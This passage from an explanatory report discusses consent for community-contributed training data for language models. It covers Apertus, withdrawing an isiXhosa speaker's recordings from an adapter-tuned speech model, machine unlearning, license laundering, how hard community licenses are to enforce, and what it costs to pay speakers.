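Some newer contributions to Apertus involve active agreement. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Apertus researchers will receive feedback that users of Proton's assistant choose to share. In October 2026, *Lia Rumantscha* reported that Apertus had become much better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, and that the organization representing Romansh speakers credited its own translation system with part of the gain. Both contributions improve a model whose base training still relies on people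 not having objected to the use of their data.

### When a contributor withdraws

Consent normally includes the right to change one's mind. But training spreads the influence of each example across many weights, so deleting a recording from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

If one of the four isiXhosa training speakers asks the makers to remove her voice, they can take her recordings offline in minutes. But people who have already downloaded them can keep using them, because the Creative Commons license for non-commercial use can't be revoked for anyone who follows its terms.

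The makers would then have to deal with the tuned model, and the only sure way to remove her influence from it is to retrain without her recordings. That would take little compute, because Rajab and colleagues tuned only the isiXhosa adapter. Pratap and colleagues put an adapter's size at about 2 million weights, or 0.2 percent of the 965 million in MMS. The best isiXhosa model took roughly 95 updates to train, and a version without her would take about 70. MMS itself would stay the same, since it never learned from her recordings. But the new adapter would have only one woman's voice to learn from and might transcribe other women less accurately.

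If the makers had tuned all of the model's weights, they could still go back to the original MMS and repeat the short training run. But they can switch an adapter off at once without affecting other languages. They could also train a separate adapter for each speaker, so that a withdrawal would require no retraining, but each adapter would then learn from only about two hours of speech.

Removing her becomes impractical if another developer adds the published recordings to a large pretraining run. Pretraining MMS took a million updates on 64 chips, and no company is likely to repeat that for one person. It might instead offer unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples by training the finished model a little more. A simple version makes this quantity as small as possible:

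$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ is the model's average error on data it should still handle well, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is its error on the withdrawn recordings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to forgetting. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse on the withdrawn recordings.

It is hard to know when to stop unlearning. A model trained without the woman's recordings would still transcribe her fairly well, because it would have learned from other isiXhosa speakers. Stopping too early leaves some of her influence in the model, and going too far may make it worse for people who sound like her. Unlearning should stop when the model matches one retrained without her recordings, but finding that point exactly requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

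Checking the model's outputs is also not enough to confirm that unlearning worked. Facts that a model seems to have forgotten can partly return, as in the experiments described earlier. Those models forgot by accident, so deliberate unlearning might last longer, but a model that doesn't repeat something may still have learned from it.

Developers can reduce the harm in advance by making a model less likely to repeat its training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues left about 2 percent of tokens out of the calculation that updates the weights, so that Apertus was never trained to reproduce whole passages word for word. It didn't reproduce test passages even after training on them 128 times. This would keep the model from repeating a withdrawn story verbatim, though it could still have learned the plot.

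The African Languages Lab, a research group that collects translations through an app, promises contributors that they can withdraw at any time. Contributors also agree to open distribution (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, *The African Languages Lab*, 2025), which makes the promise hard to keep. Once other users approve a translation, it can become the source for further translations. If a Twi speaker withdraws a sentence that someone else has already translated into Ewe, the lab must decide whether to remove the Ewe version too.

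The lab also combined its contributors' work with text mined from the web and tuned all the weights of a small Llama model, because the gains from a method similar to adapters had been too small. The Llama model had no explicit training in the lab's languages, whereas MMS could already transcribe isiXhosa. Keeping a community's contribution separate may work best when the underlying model already has some ability in the language. For the languages that pretraining covers worst, a community might have to choose between a useful model and one it can easily withdraw from.

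### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

A community license helps only if its owner can discover a violation and act on it. There is no well-known court ruling on the Kaitiakitanga, NOODL or Esethu licenses, so nobody can be sure what they cover. For example, a license on training data may or may not limit what people can do with a model trained on that data.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes it as legally unsettled whether a model trained on articles with restrictive licenses can itself have an open license. So the author kept the model tuned on all 2,657 articles private and released another tuned on the 1,431 with permissive licenses. However, the released model started from weights trained on other abstracts whose licenses the author hadn't checked individually.

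Licenses also get lost as data moves around. Someone may copy a dataset from its original page to a code repository, translate it or merge it into a larger collection. A crawler may pick up any of these copies, and the next developer sees only the latest label. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, gives an example. Stanford released its Alpaca dataset for non-commercial use, but a Tamil translation of it carries the GPL, a software license that permits commercial use. A company that trusted the label could break Stanford's terms without knowing it.

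Kandpal and colleagues rejected several large sources because they couldn't trust the license labels. They call it "license laundering" when someone redistributes a work under the wrong license. They point out that the license on a web collection often covers only the collection, while the writers keep the rights to their documents. A dataset labeled "open" could therefore include a community's stories even though its publisher had no right to release them.

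Robots.txt offers limited protection because crawlers can ignore it. A community that hosts its dataset on someone else's platform also depends on that platform's settings. Requiring users to log in and accept the terms is a stronger barrier, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing a copy.

A community would also struggle to prove that a company used its data, because most commercial developers keep their training data secret. It could plant a few distinctive invented sentences in its dataset and later check whether a model can complete them. But a model trained like Apertus might fail to complete them even if it had seen them many times, because the technique that protects contributors from being quoted also hides evidence that their words were used. This matters less for Apertus itself, because the team published the means to reconstruct its training data.

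Communities can still complain without going to court. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorized data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. Deletion would stop new downloads from those repositories but wouldn't undo any training already done.

### Releasing or withholding

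If enforcement is this weak, the surest way to keep control of a dataset is not to publish it. Rajab and colleagues describe a team that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team didn't release them because no license would have ensured that the people who made the data benefited.

Te Hiku Media also withholds its data, but it lets people use the resulting tools on terms it sets. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) describes the station's models as built only from material given with full consent. That is too strong, since the station also used old broadcasts, but at least its bilingual speech model is not built on another company's. Because outsiders have neither the recordings nor the weights, the station could honor a withdrawal of consent without tracking down copies.

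Withholding data gives up the benefits of openness, such as outside checks and better general-purpose models. Developers may also use whatever text they can find instead, which for many languages is scripture. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, borrows the term "language data flaring" for the waste of African language material left unused in archives, like gas burned off at an oil well.

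A community can set different terms for different material. It could publish ordinary sentences, keep genealogies and ceremonial speech private, and offer a transcription service trained on all of it. It would need to test the service first, because a model can sometimes reveal its training data.

### What community data costs

Paying people to write a small dataset is affordable. If writing and checking one answer takes 20 minutes and the project pays $18 an hour, the rate for the CARE preference dataset, then 80 answers, the size of the PALMS dataset, would take 27 hours and cost $480. A set of 1,000 would take 333 hours and cost $6,000. These figures leave out recruitment, software and the meetings where people agree on terms. Those could easily cost more than the writing.

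People's time is often scarcer than money. The 1,000 answers would take one person more than eight weeks, and a small language may have only a handful of speakers with the right knowledge. Marivate writes that annotation often goes unpaid, and that fair licensing takes a lot of time and trust. After the dataset is finished, speakers still need to check each new model's answers for fluency, safety and cultural fit. Fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any test of language models, so developers have no standard way to measure progress in most of them.

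Marivate thinks speakers' judgment is worth the cost, because without it researchers may report progress that isn't real. Marivate has a stake in this as a co-author of the isiXhosa dataset paper and an affiliate of Lelapa AI, the company behind the dataset. But Te Hiku's experience supports the argument, since its specialists found gibberish in transcripts from a model whose error rate had improved.

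That is a better argument for paying speakers to check models than for paying them to write large training sets. A project with 300 hours of speakers' time might do well to reserve much of it for testing. Paying speakers is also easier to justify when their work has other uses. An elder's recorded explanation of a funeral custom can help the community's children even if no model is ever trained on it.
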